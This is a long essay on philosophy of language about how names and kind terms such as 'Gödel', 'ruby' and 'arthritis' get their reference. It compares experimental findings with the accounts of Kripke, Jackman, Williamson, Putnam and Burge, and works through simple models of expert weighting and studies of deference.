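In 2004 Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published an experiment on whether people outside philosophy agree with Kripke. They gave undergraduates in the United States and Hong Kong a version of the story in which a man called John believes only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the theorem, and asked whom John is talking about when he uses the name. The American students were more likely than the Hong Kong students to choose the man who stole the manuscript over the man who made the discovery. Machery and his colleagues argued that if such reactions depend on where people grew up, philosophers shouldn't treat their own as good evidence about reference.

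Many researchers have since repeated the experiment. A meta-analysis pooled 13 studies, with 4,691 participants from places including France, the Netherlands, Japan and Mongolia. The table gives its estimates of how often people chose Kripke's answer, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Stories | Westerners | East Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories, original design | 55% (50–59) | 36% (32–41) |
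| All stories and designs | 58% (52–62) | 50% (41–59) |

The cultural difference appears only in the Gödel stories. Most of the other stories are about a name like "Jonah", whose bearer was a real man about whom later generations believe only legends. The results also vary widely between studies. Across all stories, the meta-analysis predicts only that between 35 and 77 per cent of Westerners in a new study would side with Kripke, and one large replication project failed to reproduce the original effect. Even so, the average difference on the Gödel stories is probably real.

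Many philosophers took Kripke's verdict to be obvious, yet only 55 per cent of the Westerners agreed with it. That is at least as awkward for him as the difference between cultures. If we decided what "talking about" means by counting how people apply it, Kripke would be narrowly right about Americans and wrong about people in Hong Kong.

### What the answers measure

The original students in Hong Kong read the story in English, which may have affected their answers. Machery and others later gave a Chinese translation to 71 students there, and 61 per cent still chose the descriptive answer.

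The wording of the question is a more serious problem. The reader knows about Schmidt, but John doesn't. John thinks he is talking about the man who proved the theorem, and a participant who chooses Schmidt may only be reporting John's point of view. When researchers asked participants whom *they* would take John to be talking about, more people in both groups chose Gödel and the gap between the groups narrowed somewhat, though this finding comes from only a handful of comparisons. *The Origin of Cross-Cultural Differences in Referential Intuitions* (Li 2021) considers perspective taking as a source of the cultural difference itself.

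"Talking about" is also ambiguous in a way that Kripke himself described. Suppose you see Smith in the distance raking leaves, mistake him for Jones, and say "Jones is raking leaves". In one sense you are talking about Smith, the man you noticed. But the name "Jones" still refers to Jones, and if he is asleep indoors, what you said is false. Philosophers call Smith the speaker's referent and Jones the semantic referent. Two experiments with participants from Norway and Bangladesh, with 75 and 60 people, reproduced the original pattern. But nearly all the participants who disagreed with Kripke answered as if they were thinking about the speaker's referent, and not as the description theory predicts. If that holds elsewhere, the experiments support the cluster theory much less than the percentages suggest.

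Studies can avoid the phrase "talking about" by asking whether a sentence such as "Gödel proved the theorem" is true. *What is in a name* (2019) reports such a study with children and adults in the United States and China. Answers already differed between the two countries at age seven, so later schooling can't explain the difference.

Ding and Liu object that Kripke's story mixes descriptions of brute facts, such as who did the proof, with descriptions of social facts, such as who has the credit for it. In their experiments, this mixing affected the share of people who agreed with Kripke. A participant who thinks of Gödel as "the famous logician" can choose Gödel and still be a cluster theorist. Ding and Liu accept that the cultural difference remains despite this criticism.

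The significance of these experiments is disputed. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, notes that the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many empirical arguments against description theories, and sees little broader significance in the result. Machery, Mallon and colleagues, in *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, reply to other critics that most of the objections miss their concern, which is with philosophical arguments that use a theory of reference as a premise. Both positions are reasonable. The experiments don't rescue the cluster theory, but they make it risky to reject a way of counting beliefs just because it conflicts with one philosopher's reaction to one story.

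### Weighting commitments by reluctance

Jackman accepts Kripke's verdict and argues that charity, properly formulated, leads to it. His first change is to count commitments instead of statements. A person's commitments include everything she would assent to if asked, such as "My bed will not turn to oatmeal when I sleep", which hardly anyone has consciously thought. They also include whatever follows from her other commitments, even if she hasn't noticed.

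Jackman ranks commitments by how entrenched they are, because there are too many to count. Someone committed to John's having exactly three dogs is also committed to his having fewer than four, fewer than five, and so on. One commitment, or set of commitments, is more entrenched than another if the speaker would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them is false. The best interpretation makes true the most entrenched set of commitments that can all be true together. Sometimes there may be no definite answer, since a person might give up A to save B, B to save C, and C to save A. Jackman doesn't regard this as a defect, because he thinks that what we mean is indefinite in the same cases.

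His example of the man who mistakes drips from air conditioners for rain shows why the ranking matters. Suppose the man has said "It is raining" 100 times, 90 times in the rain and 10 times under an air conditioner. He is also committed to the claim that rain doesn't come from air conditioners. If "rain" has its ordinary meaning, this claim and 90 of his remarks are true. If "rain" covers drips too, all 100 remarks are true and only the claim is false, so a simple count favours the wider meaning. But the man would take back all ten remarks sooner than conclude that some rain comes from air conditioners. His commitment is therefore more entrenched than the ten remarks together, and "rain" has its ordinary meaning.

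Adding up fixed weights wouldn't quite capture this. If each remark has a weight of 1, the commitment needs a weight of more than 10 to outweigh ten of them. But the man would presumably react the same way after a hundred such mistakes, or a thousand, so no finite weight is high enough for every case. Jackman's rule compares whole sets of commitments according to which set the speaker would keep, and that may not depend on the number of mistakes.

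Even if 65 of every 100 stones that people called "rubies" were spinels, the word could refer only to corundum, provided that buyers who learned the facts would have said "Then those weren't rubies". If they would have said "So there are two kinds of ruby", the word referred to both minerals. Jewellers did eventually stop calling spinels rubies, but this is weak evidence of what their predecessors would have done, because chemists had by then given jewellers a new reason to care about composition.

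Jackman treats Gödel in the same way. People rarely say that a memory is about whatever event caused it, or that testimony about a man has to originate with that man, but their behaviour shows that they assume both. If I discover that the person I thought I remembered meeting could not have caused my memory, I conclude that I must have been thinking of someone else. Similarly, if a hermit who had no contact with anyone happened to fit everything we believe about Thales, the early Greek philosopher, hardly anyone would say that we had been talking about the hermit. Commitments of this kind support most of what we believe about the world, so giving them up to save a few beliefs about Thales, or the belief that Gödel proved a theorem, would undermine more beliefs than it saved. "Gödel" can therefore refer to Gödel even if nearly everything a speaker believes about him is false.

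Jackman uses the same approach for words whose users defer to others, such as "arthritis". He defends this way of interpreting people by starting with how we interpret ourselves. When I discover a conflict among my own commitments, I keep the more entrenched ones, because that is what being more entrenched means. I therefore can't avoid interpreting myself so that my most entrenched commitments are true. Understanding someone else means seeing the world as she sees it, while recognising that she may be wrong about it. So when her commitments conflict, we should take the false ones to be those she would give up if she knew what we know.

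According to Jackman, what a speaker would say with better information determines what her words referred to, but it doesn't give her beliefs she didn't have. Suppose I call a salamander a lizard, and would correct myself on learning more. Jackman says I don't already believe that it is a salamander. I would then say that my earlier remark was false, and a good interpreter should say so too.

### Whether the weights explain anything

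Suppose we want to know whether a speaker's causal commitments are more entrenched than her belief that Gödel proved the theorem. We tell her that Schmidt proved it. If she says "Then Gödel didn't prove it", we conclude that the causal commitments are more entrenched and that her name refers to Gödel. But her answer already treats the name as referring to Gödel. Had she taken it to refer to Schmidt, she would have said something like "So Gödel's real name was Schmidt". The entrenchment we attribute to her commitments therefore seems to be just her judgment about reference, redescribed. Jackman comes close to admitting this when he writes that such reactions are "partially constitutive" of the commitment.

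Jackman does offer some evidence that doesn't depend on people's verdicts about reference. A woman who hears a doctor say that calcium supplements promote arthritis will usually believe it, which makes sense only if she assumes that she and the doctor mean the same thing by "arthritis". Jackman also says that an interpreter can't assume that people have the causal commitments, and that if the evidence for them is missing, Kripke's verdict would be wrong for those people. He concedes that if people accept correction only to make communication easier, the case for this kind of commitment is much weaker. So an investigation could show that people lack these commitments.

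But evidence of this kind mostly shows that people *have* causal commitments, while the argument needs those commitments to outrank the belief about the theorem. It is hard to see how to establish that ranking without asking what speakers would say about Gödel. The rule therefore describes which referent a speaker would settle on, and treats that choice as correct, but it doesn't explain much about why she would make it. The rule is still useful for finding out what "ruby" meant in 1400, because it directs attention to how people would have responded to a test rather than to how often they called each stone a ruby. But it doesn't remove the worry, raised by the history of jade, that people may respond to new facts by deciding on a new use.

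The experiments make the theory's consequences look stranger. If we take the answers at face value, some speakers would stick with Schmidt, so on Jackman's account they refer to Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Two students who learned the name in the same lecture could then be referring to different men. Jackman could reply that both are committed to speaking the same language as everyone around them, and that this matters more to them than the theorem does. He could also say that a questionnaire answer is a poor guide to what someone would do after learning about a real Schmidt. Both replies are plausible, but they rely on dispositions that nobody has measured.

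### A stranger in plain view

Timothy Williamson returns to counting, as Wilson and others did, but he counts knowledge instead of truths. In his example, Emanuel is wrongly confident that he can read people's characters and life stories in their faces. He looks at Celia, a stranger a few feet away, and forms many beliefs that he would express with "She is ...". None of them is true of Celia, but by coincidence they are all true of Elsie, a woman he has never seen or heard of.

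Suppose the list has eight items, and that Emanuel also believes "She is standing in front of me". Eight of his nine beliefs are true if "she" refers to Elsie, but only one is true if it refers to Celia. On a rule that maximises true belief, he is therefore talking about Elsie, which Williamson calls "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad". But Emanuel wouldn't *know* any of those eight things about Elsie, because he would be right by sheer luck. He does know that Celia is standing in front of him, since he can see her, so a rule that maximises knowledge makes Celia the referent.

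Williamson (2004), in *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, proposed that reference by its nature maximises knowledge rather than truth. On a causal theory, Emanuel refers to Celia because he is causally connected to her in the right way, but it is hard to specify which way is right. Williamson can say that the right connections are those that let people acquire knowledge. His principle might also work for numbers and other abstract things, which don't cause anything. And it doesn't favour an interpretation for making people's beliefs true by accident. Interpreting Stone Age people as asserting many truths of quantum mechanics might make much of what they said true, but it would attribute little knowledge to them, because they had no way of finding such things out.

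Knowledge maximisation also seems to give Kripke's answer about Gödel. If the name referred to Schmidt, a student taught that "Gödel proved the theorem" would have a true belief, but only by luck, because the testimony she relied on began with a lie. If it refers to Gödel, that belief is false, but she may still know that he was a logician or that textbooks mention him.

Williamson wanted the principle partly to answer sceptics who say that we might systematically misapply ordinary concepts, such as mountain or knowledge. If beliefs tend by their nature to be knowledge, they also tend to be true, so massive error of this kind is unlikely. He admits that this doesn't explain how we know anything in a particular case. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, later adapted the principle to the interpretation of AI systems.

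### How to count what somebody knows

In *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, Al-Khalfa tests the principle on names by building small models and adding up the results. The main model uses Kripke's example of mistaken identity, in which a speaker who met Jones at the market yesterday sees Smith raking leaves today and takes him for Jones. She accepts both "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy is raking leaves", but "Jones" should still refer to Jones.

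One way to maximise knowledge is to count the *sentences* that express something the speaker knows. She knows that Smith is raking leaves, because she can see him. If "Jones" referred to Smith, "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy is raking leaves" would both express this knowledge, but if it refers to Jones, only the second does. Each new fact she learns by watching Smith therefore adds two sentences to the count if "Jones" refers to Smith, but only one if it refers to Jones. The other way is to count the *facts* she can express, so that two sentences expressing the same fact count once. This helps until she has another phrase for Jones, such as "that guy" for the man at the market. Then she can express everything she knows about Jones without using his name, so this method allows the name to refer to anyone.

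Al-Khalfa also tries both methods on a version of the "Madagascar" case in which Marco Polo lands on the island and stays there into old age. The table lists the winner's score first.

| Case | Right referent | Counting sentences | Counting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith raking leaves | Jones | Smith (6–4) | Jones (4–2) |
| The same, with more facts about Smith and a second phrase for Jones | Jones | Smith (14–11) | Tie (7–7) |
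| "Madagascar" when Polo arrives | Mainland | Island (6–5) | Mainland (5–2) |
| "Madagascar" when Polo is eighty | Island | Island (12–8) | Mainland (8–5) |

Neither method gets every case right. Counting sentences gives the right result for the old Polo, but it would have given the same result if he had learned just as much in one busy afternoon, when most people would say the name still referred to the mainland. The problem remains in larger communities. Suppose 100 people each know 10 facts about Jones, but 30 of them mistake Smith for Jones and each learn 100 facts about Smith in a single day. The community then has 3,000 sentences that are true of Smith and only 1,000 that are true of Jones. The other 70 people may add a few correct remarks, such as "Jones is not this guy", but these are too few to change the result.

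These models hold fixed what the speaker knows and determine only what her words refer to, whereas Williamson wants to settle both together. Al-Khalfa replies that the two interpretations of "Jones" can attribute exactly the same knowledge to her, so knowledge can't make one better than the other. This seems right, and the same examples count against maximising true belief. Jackman's rule does better here. A speaker who learned of her mistake would say "Oh, that wasn't Jones", however much she had found out about Smith by watching him.

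### Reference without knowledge

McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, argues that people can refer to things about which they know nothing relevant. He changes the story so that Emanuel sees only Celia's reflection, which makes "She is standing in front of me" false too. If that was Emanuel's only belief about her besides the invented life story, he expresses no knowledge if "she" refers to Celia and none if it refers to Elsie. The principle therefore favors neither, even though he is obviously still thinking about Celia.

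McGlynn's other case doesn't depend on limiting what the person believes. Jane is taking part in a trial of a hallucinogenic drug. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is real, and Helen looks no more solid than the rest. Jane keeps her attention on Helen and thinks "She has green eyes" and "She is freckled", both of which are true. These thoughts are about Helen, but McGlynn doubts that they amount to knowledge, because Jane is aware that she will hallucinate during the trial and could easily have been attending to one of the figures who aren't there.

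One could insist that Jane does know that Helen has green eyes. Williamson has another option, which he used against a similar objection from M. G. F. Martin. Suppose I see two identical pink objects and think "That is pink" about the one on the left. I would have known it was pink whichever object "that" referred to. Williamson suggests that I open something like a mental file on the left-hand object, through which I *could* acquire knowledge of it, even if I never do. Jane's attention to Helen might count as the same sort of connection. McGlynn admits that he has no counterexample to this weaker claim, but it no longer implies that people know most of what they believe, so it doesn't help against the sceptic.

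### A buyer who can't tell rubies from spinels

McGlynn doesn't discuss gems, but his reason for denying that Jane has knowledge causes even more trouble for "ruby". He holds that a belief is knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that similar beliefs, formed on a similar basis in situations that could easily have come about, would be true as well. The word "similar" is there because of lucky guesses. If I guess that 78 and 96 make 174, my belief couldn't have been false, but I could easily have guessed 173 instead, so I don't know it. (McGlynn's own text gives the sum as 172, which is presumably a slip.)

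In a market where 65 of every 100 stones called rubies are spinels, a buyer picks up a real ruby and says "This is a ruby". If the word means corundum, he is right, and that stone could hardly have been anything else. But he could easily have picked up the spinel next to it and said the same thing, so he doesn't know that it is a ruby. If the word means spinel, he is right when he says this of the 65 spinels, but he doesn't know that either, for the same reason. He does know that each stone is a clear red gem, at least if nobody is selling coloured glass.

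The earlier example also had 40 denials by dealers. If these dealers had tested the stones and found them too soft, they knew the stones weren't corundum. The scores for all 140 judgements are then as follows.

| Candidate referent | True judgements | Judgements that are knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Corundum | 75 | 40 |
| Spinel | 65 | 0 |
| Red gem | 100 | 100 |

Counting knowledge improves on counting truths by eliminating spinel, but it puts "red gem" further ahead of corundum. Corundum now needs more than 100 denials to win, instead of more than 65, because the 35 occasions on which buyers correctly called corundum "ruby" no longer count in its favour. The rule favours whatever ordinary buyers can recognise by sight, which in this case is colour.

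Emanuel's case was easier because he only had to see that a woman was in front of him, not tell Celia from every woman who looked like her. To know that something is a ruby, one usually has to rule out the common look-alikes. If only one stone in ten thousand were a spinel, most philosophers would probably allow that a buyer could know he had a ruby, and corundum would regain more than the 35 points it lost. So knowledge maximisation works well for "ruby" when mistakes are rare, but simple counting does too. Weakening the principle to *potential* knowledge doesn't help, because looking at the stones is a first step towards knowledge of both minerals for anyone who goes on to test them.

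Williamson's best reply is that we shouldn't interpret buyers one at a time, because words belong to a public language and get their meanings from what the whole community does with them. A buyer who hears "This is a ruby" from a dealer who has weighed the stone in water may well know that it is one, even though he couldn't have found out himself. With enough testimony of this kind, the community could have more knowledge if "ruby" means corundum than if it means "red gem". But all of that knowledge would come from the few people in the market who can tell the stones apart.

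## Gold and arthritis: giving more weight to experts and careful uses

In 1975 Putnam argued that many words depend on a division of linguistic labour, in which most speakers rely on a few experts to identify the things those words refer to. His main example was gold. Millions of people buy and wear gold, but very few can tell it from a good imitation. The rest don't have to learn how, because they can take a doubtful ring to someone who can test it.

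Other speakers are supposed to accept the expert's verdict. In *Deference in Categorisation*, Braisby (2001) gives the example of a gold watch that a metallurgist pronounces "not gold". Other things being equal, the owner should then stop calling it gold. Putnam made a similar point about elms, which he couldn't tell from other trees. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, Devitt and Porter (2021) explain that, on Putnam's theory, his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had borrowed it, ultimately from biologists.

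This suggests that when we count uses of a word, an expert's should count for more than anyone else's. Putnam's picture is more extreme, because if ordinary speakers borrow the referent from the experts, their own mistakes about elms count for nothing. That fits badly with his clause about "most of the stuff" that a community has called "water", which treats all speakers alike. The two ideas conflict over "ruby" if the public was mostly wrong and the experts were mostly right.

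### A patient with arthritis in his thigh

Tyler Burge published the other standard example in 1979. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it, including that it is in his wrists and fingers and that it makes joints stiff. He tells his doctor that he fears it has spread to his thigh. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else could be wrong with his leg.

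Burge concluded that the patient held a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some wider ailment. If the patient had grown up with the same body and private history in a community where people also used "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh, his remark would have been true. What he means therefore depends partly on how other people use the word.

Simply counting true beliefs gets this case wrong. Jackman calls the rival candidate "tharthritis", a category that includes both arthritis and the trouble in the patient's thigh. If the patient has twenty beliefs that he would express with "arthritis", and only the one about his thigh is mistaken, then taking the word to refer to arthritis makes nineteen of them true, while taking it to refer to tharthritis makes all twenty true.

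As with "Gödel", Jackman's solution is that the patient is more firmly committed to sharing a language with his doctor than to his belief about his thigh. The evidence is that, when corrected, the patient thinks he said something false. Someone who thought he had been using a private word would say instead that he had spoken truly but misleadingly. Jackman doesn't conclude that "arthritis" simply means "whatever my community calls arthritis", because that description would be wrong if, for instance, the community had changed its usage since the patient learned the word.

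Giving extra weight to doctors' uses leads to the same verdict as Jackman's rule here, but the two approaches can disagree in other cases. Suppose a stubborn patient says that doctors may use the word "arthritis" as they like, but that what he has in his thigh is arthritis. On Jackman's rule, he probably does mean tharthritis. If doctors' uses outweigh everyone else's, he means arthritis and is wrong to think he has it in his thigh. The second verdict seems right if he still expects the pharmacist to understand him, but less clearly right if he is a hermit.

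Burge's example also doesn't depend on a hidden nature like the chemical structure of gold. Miller (2007), in *Under Pressure from the Empirical Data*, notes that Burge's theory is among those that don't assume ordinary speakers believe in such natures. A metallurgist has authority about gold because she can test it, while Burge's doctor has authority about arthritis because doctors maintain the definition of "arthritis". Ruby is more like gold than arthritis in this respect. Burge's patient is also one mistaken man among people who mostly use the word correctly, so his case can't show what happens when only experts use a word correctly.

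### How much weight the experts need

Suppose people apply "ruby" only to corundum and spinel, and we want to know when extra weight for experts makes corundum the referent. Experts make a share $e$ of the applications, and a share $a$ of theirs are to corundum. Everyone else makes the remaining $1-e$, and a share $l$ of those are to corundum. An expert's use has weight $w$, and any other use has weight 1. The scores are

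$$\text{corundum} = w e a + (1-e)\,l, \qquad \text{spinel} = w e (1-a) + (1-e)(1-l).$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that corundum wins if

$$w\,e\,(2a-1) > (1-e)(1-2l).$$

The left side is the experts' lead for corundum, and the right side is the public's lead for spinel. Take 1,000 applications with $e = 0.05$, $a = 0.9$ and $l = 0.3$. The experts apply the word to corundum 45 times and to spinel 5 times, a lead of 40 for corundum. The public applies it to corundum 285 times and to spinel 665 times, a lead of 380 for spinel. An expert's use must therefore count for more than 9.5 ordinary uses for corundum to come out ahead.

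The next table keeps $l$ at 0.3 and gives the weight that $w$ must exceed for other values.

| Experts' share of applications | Experts 60% accurate | Experts 90% accurate | Experts 100% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 49.5 | 39.6 |
| 5% | 38 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 8 | 2 | 1.6 |

Having good experts talk more helps a lot, much more than making them infallible, which adds only a little. It would be odd if "ruby" changed its referent because jewellers talked more. A defender of the principle can avoid this by giving the experts as a group a fixed share of the total weight, however often they speak. With the same accuracies, that share needs to be more than a third.

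No weight on the experts' uses is enough for corundum to win if $a$ is 0.5 or less. At exactly 0.5, the experts' correct and mistaken uses cancel out, and below that, every increase in $w$ adds more to spinel's total than to corundum's. Even if we count only the experts' uses, as Putnam's picture suggests, corundum wins only if the experts are right more than half the time, so the majority standard still applies, but to a smaller group of people.

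Weighting can also do harm. At Jegdalek the geologist was wrong about the stones and the local people were right. Suppose that were typical, with ordinary speakers right 60 per cent of the time and experts 30 per cent. If experts again make 5 per cent of the applications, corundum wins only while $w$ is *below* 9.5. A weight of 10, which is enough for corundum to win in the first market, would therefore make it lose in this one.

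As before, "corundum or spinel" wins under any weighting unless people also make denials. Suppose that the experts in the first example also looked at 40 other spinels and said "not a ruby". "Corundum or spinel" then scores $50w + 950$ and "corundum" scores $85w + 285$, so "corundum" wins if $w$ exceeds 19. If the experts had said "not a ruby" of five spinels or fewer, "corundum" would have lost at any weight, because they had called five spinels "ruby" themselves.

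### Did anyone before 1783 pass the mark?

Nobody seems to have recorded how often any dealer was right. Someone who weighed loose stones in water, as al-Biruni did, would have been right far more than half the time, so $a$ was probably high among people in the Arabic and Persian trade who tested their stones. But this method doesn't work on a stone set in a crown, and there is no comparable evidence for jewellers in London or Paris.

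Without a test, a good eye might not have been enough. Imagine a dealer who recognises 95 per cent of rubies and 80 per cent of spinels. If 35 of every 100 stones he sees are rubies and the rest are spinels, he calls about 46 of them "ruby" and is right about 33, so $a$ is about 0.72. If only 10 in 100 are rubies, he calls 27 or 28 stones "ruby" and is right about 9 or 10, so $a$ falls to about 0.35, although his eye is just as good. Counting his denials corrects for this, since he also declined to call 72 of the 90 spinels "ruby". A theory that gives experts extra weight should therefore count what they reject at least as carefully as what they accept.

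### Choosing experts without knowing the referent

We can't choose the experts by their accuracy, because we can't measure accuracy until we know what the word refers to. Imagine a treasurer who weighs every stone and calls only the corundum "ruby". If "ruby" means spinel, he is the least accurate speaker in the market. An interpreter who trusts him because he is accurate has already decided that the word means corundum. The weights need some other basis, and there are several candidates.

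One way to identify experts is to see whom people defer to, which we can observe without knowing what their words refer to. Braisby (2003), in *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds*, chose experts roughly this way for an experiment. Thirty people rated various occupations on knowledge of the chemistry of household substances and on how far they would trust each one's judgement. Chemists had the highest combined score, 5.7 out of 7, and shoppers scored 2.3. But people can consult somebody who shares their mistake. A king who takes every large red stone for a ruby won't be corrected by a jeweller who does the same. Deference can also run in a circle, with buyers trusting dealers, dealers trusting miners, and miners judging by what buyers will pay.

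Agreement between independent tests is a better sign of whose uses deserve more weight. If a dealer gets the same two piles whether she sorts the stones by hardness or by weight in water, she has found a real difference, whichever pile she calls "ruby". We can then give her uses more weight without assuming which pile is the right one. But some tests detect the wrong difference. A dealer who tries every stone with a steel file will reject all the glass and accept all the spinels. He is careful and his results are repeatable, but his test is only right if "ruby" means "red gem", and he is systematically wrong if it means corundum.

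Having money at stake is another sign of careful use, because people who lose money by their mistakes tend to check. This sign is useful only if rubies and spinels sell for different prices and someone eventually finds out which stone is which. In a town where everyone takes spinel for ruby, both sell for the price of a ruby, so a dealer who can't tell them apart loses nothing. Where buyers pay more for rubies, a seller profits by calling a spinel a ruby, so by this criterion what people say when they buy probably deserves more weight than what they say when they sell.

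The marks are more convincing together. A treasurer whom others consult, who weighs the stones and answers for the losses, is probably a better guide than the public. Combining the marks is a sensible reply to the charge of circularity, and most of us choose experts in much this way. But it still assumes that "ruby" names a mineral, so it doesn't address the view that the word meant "red gem".

### Experts who disagree or want something else

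Experts may also be divided. Soddy and Russell, both excellent chemists, at first differed over whether radium G was lead. Jylkkä (2008), in *Concepts and Reference*, describes how this could happen with the word "cat". The animals we call cats might share a line of descent, a genome and a physical make-up, and he thinks that speakers, "possibly some experts", have some freedom to decide which of these makes something a cat. He accepts that the word's reference is partly unsettled until they decide. Giving experts extra weight doesn't help here, because if half of them apply a word to a doubtful case and half refuse, their votes cancel at any value of $w$.

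Devitt and Porter suggest that biologists and chemists mostly want words for explaining things, while the rest of us often want them for practical reasons. Few people outside science have any use for molybdenum, so if they use the word at all, they probably borrow its reference from scientists. People had uses for water and salmon long before chemistry or genetics existed, and may pick them out mainly by the properties that matter in a kitchen. Devitt and Porter, who initially supported the causal theory, conclude that ordinary speakers borrow reference less than the theory implies.

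There is some evidence for this. In a 1994 experiment described by Braisby, the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people were less likely to count tears than pond water as a type of water, although they thought tears contained more H₂O. Experts may have had too much influence over whether people call whales fish. Devitt and Porter endorse John Dupré's argument that the public was "duped" into thinking science had shown that whales aren't fish, when neither "whale" nor "fish" is really a scientific term. He points out that we exclude dolphins from whales because they aren't big enough, which is hardly a zoological reason.

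A defender could let the weights vary with the purpose, so that zoologists count most in a museum and oil merchants in a warehouse. That would fit *Maurice v. Judd*, but "fish" would then have at least two meanings. Devitt and Porter think chemists might use "water" with one meaning in the laboratory and another at home, but they doubt that ordinary speakers do, since they show little sign of using the word in two regular ways. They prefer to say that the word has one meaning, which depends partly on deep structure and partly on familiar properties, and that there is no definite answer when these conflict.

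The problem does not arise for Burge's patient because he and his doctor both want a word that will lead to the right treatment. Gem buyers' aims varied more, since some cared about the mineral and others mainly about the colour.

### Careful speakers who are not experts

A person can use a word carefully without being an expert. For example, she might take a stone to the window and look twice before saying what it is. She isn't joking or trying to sell it, and she would take back her remark if someone showed her a reason to. An expert can be careless, as when he calls a brooch gold after glancing at it across a dinner table. So we could give extra weight to careful uses, whoever makes them.

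The inequality also applies to careful uses in place of expert ones. Care removes mistakes that come from haste or poor light, such as taking a garnet for a ruby. It doesn't help much with spinel, which looks like ruby in good light too. If care raises an ordinary buyer's accuracy from 0.3 to 0.4, the buyer still applies the word mostly to spinel, and giving careful uses more weight makes the problem worse.

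Jylkkä sets a higher standard for careful judgements. We usually recognise things by quickly comparing them with typical examples, as when we call a shiny yellow lump gold. In a thought experiment, we can instead specify all the relevant facts and then ask whether the lump is gold. He thinks these considered judgements determine what a word refers to, provided they are well informed. Suppose a speaker says that water is anything containing hydrogen. Jylkkä would first check that she understands how molecules produce the properties of water, and perhaps have her talk to a scientist. If she still said it, he would take her to be using "water" in an unusual way rather than making an error.

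This gives experts and ordinary speakers different roles. A gemmologist knows that a stone is spinel, but whether a spinel is a ruby depends on what speakers in general would say once she had told them. Her authority on the first question doesn't obviously extend to the second. On this view we should add her information to everyone else's and ask them again, rather than multiply her uses of "ruby" by 9.5 or any other number. That is close to Jackman's rule and has the same drawback, which is that we can't ask speakers who died in 1400, and nobody asked them at the time.

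### Experiments on deference

Psychologists have tested how far people let experts correct them. In another of Malt's studies, from 1990, participants read about objects halfway between two categories, such as a tree between an oak and a maple. For natural kinds, 75 per cent chose "ask an expert" to settle what the thing was. For artefacts, such as something between a boat and a ship, 63 per cent chose "call it whichever you want". But as Braisby observes, a person can ask for an expert's opinion and then ignore it.

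Braisby therefore told people what the experts had said. In his 2001 study, psychology students imagined buying an apple, potato, salmon or chicken and reading on the packet that it was genetically modified. The food looked, felt, smelled and tasted normal. Some versions added that around half of its genes came from other members of the same broad group (other fish, for a salmon) or from outside that group. Ninety students also read that "most biologists" thought the food was or was not, for example, a salmon. Another 62 read the same stories with "shoppers" instead of "biologists". The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the biologists or shoppers.

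| What the packet said | Biologists: "is" | Biologists: "is not" | Shoppers: "is" | Shoppers: "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified | 87.5 | 75.6 | 86.4 | 36.4 |
| Half its genes from the same group | 85.8 | 76.7 | 71.3 | 55.0 |
| Half its genes from outside the group | 62.9 | 72.7 | 44.3 | 68.8 |

In an earlier test with no outside opinion, people called a modified salmon a salmon in 96 per cent of answers, so their agreeing with others who call it one tells us little. The "is not" columns are more informative because they show how often people dropped a word that nearly everyone would otherwise have used. They did so in about three quarters of answers when biologists rejected the word, and in more than a third when shoppers did. Some participants resisted on principle, including one who wrote that if biologists said it was not a fruit, "that's not OK".

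The chemical study used water, salt, soap and vitamin C that a manufacturer had altered so much that they needed a new formula. With no outside opinion, people accepted the old name about half the time. Sixty people who read chemists' opinions accepted it 75 per cent of the time when the chemists did and 10 per cent when the chemists rejected it. Another 60 who read shoppers' opinions accepted it about 48 per cent of the time when the shoppers did and 28 per cent when the shoppers rejected it. Half of the first group always followed the chemists, and 15 per cent of the second group always followed the shoppers.

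So the experts' opinion moved people roughly two to three times as far as the shoppers' did. That is well below 9.5, but the comparison is loose because these numbers measure influence on what people say next, while $w$ is supposed to measure how much a use contributes to what a word refers to. Still, they suggest that people give experts extra weight without treating them as the only speakers who matter.

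The reason people defer is less clear. Braisby concludes from the results that both hidden structure and appearance affect how people classify things, because some people followed shoppers, who have no special knowledge of genes. The results also count against a strict split between experts who supply facts and ordinary speakers who apply the word. When students learned only that half of a salmon's genes came from animals that aren't fish, about half of their answers still called it a salmon. Adding the biologists' verdict shifted the answers one way or the other. The students may have accepted the biologists' authority over the word or assumed that the biologists knew something else about the fish.

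Some of the deference may have little to do with biology. Braisby and Hanlon (2010), in *Categorisation, Deference and Cognitive Style*, repeated the test of genetically modified food with 40 people, half of them students. In every story, 53 per cent followed the biologists, while 35 per cent never did. The participants also took a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complicated figures. Among those who did worse at it, 89 per cent always deferred, compared with 23 per cent of those who did better. Earlier research had linked poor performance on such tests to being easily swayed by other people's judgements. If the meaning of each person's words depended on their own willingness to defer, two neighbours could mean different things by "salmon" because one of them is better at finding hidden shapes. That is a good reason to make deference a feature of the community, as Burge and Putnam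 did.

### Whether people call earlier uses mistaken

Braisby asked whether the thing in the packet *is* a salmon, but for "ruby" we also want to know whether people would say the earlier uses had been wrong. The usual test case is Putnam's story in which all the things we call cats turn out to be robots. If "cat" refers to whatever has the inner structure of the things we have been calling cats, people were right to call them cats but wrong to think they were mammals. If "cat" means a furry mammal that meows, there never were any cats, and people were wrong to call the robots cats.

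A 1996 study by Braisby, Bradley Franks and James Hampton found that only 58 per cent of answers in one experiment, and 76 per cent in another, fitted the first view. Many people also gave the same verdict on two conflicting statements: that Tibby is a cat although she isn't a mammal, and that she is a robot and not a cat. The researchers concluded that such words have two senses.

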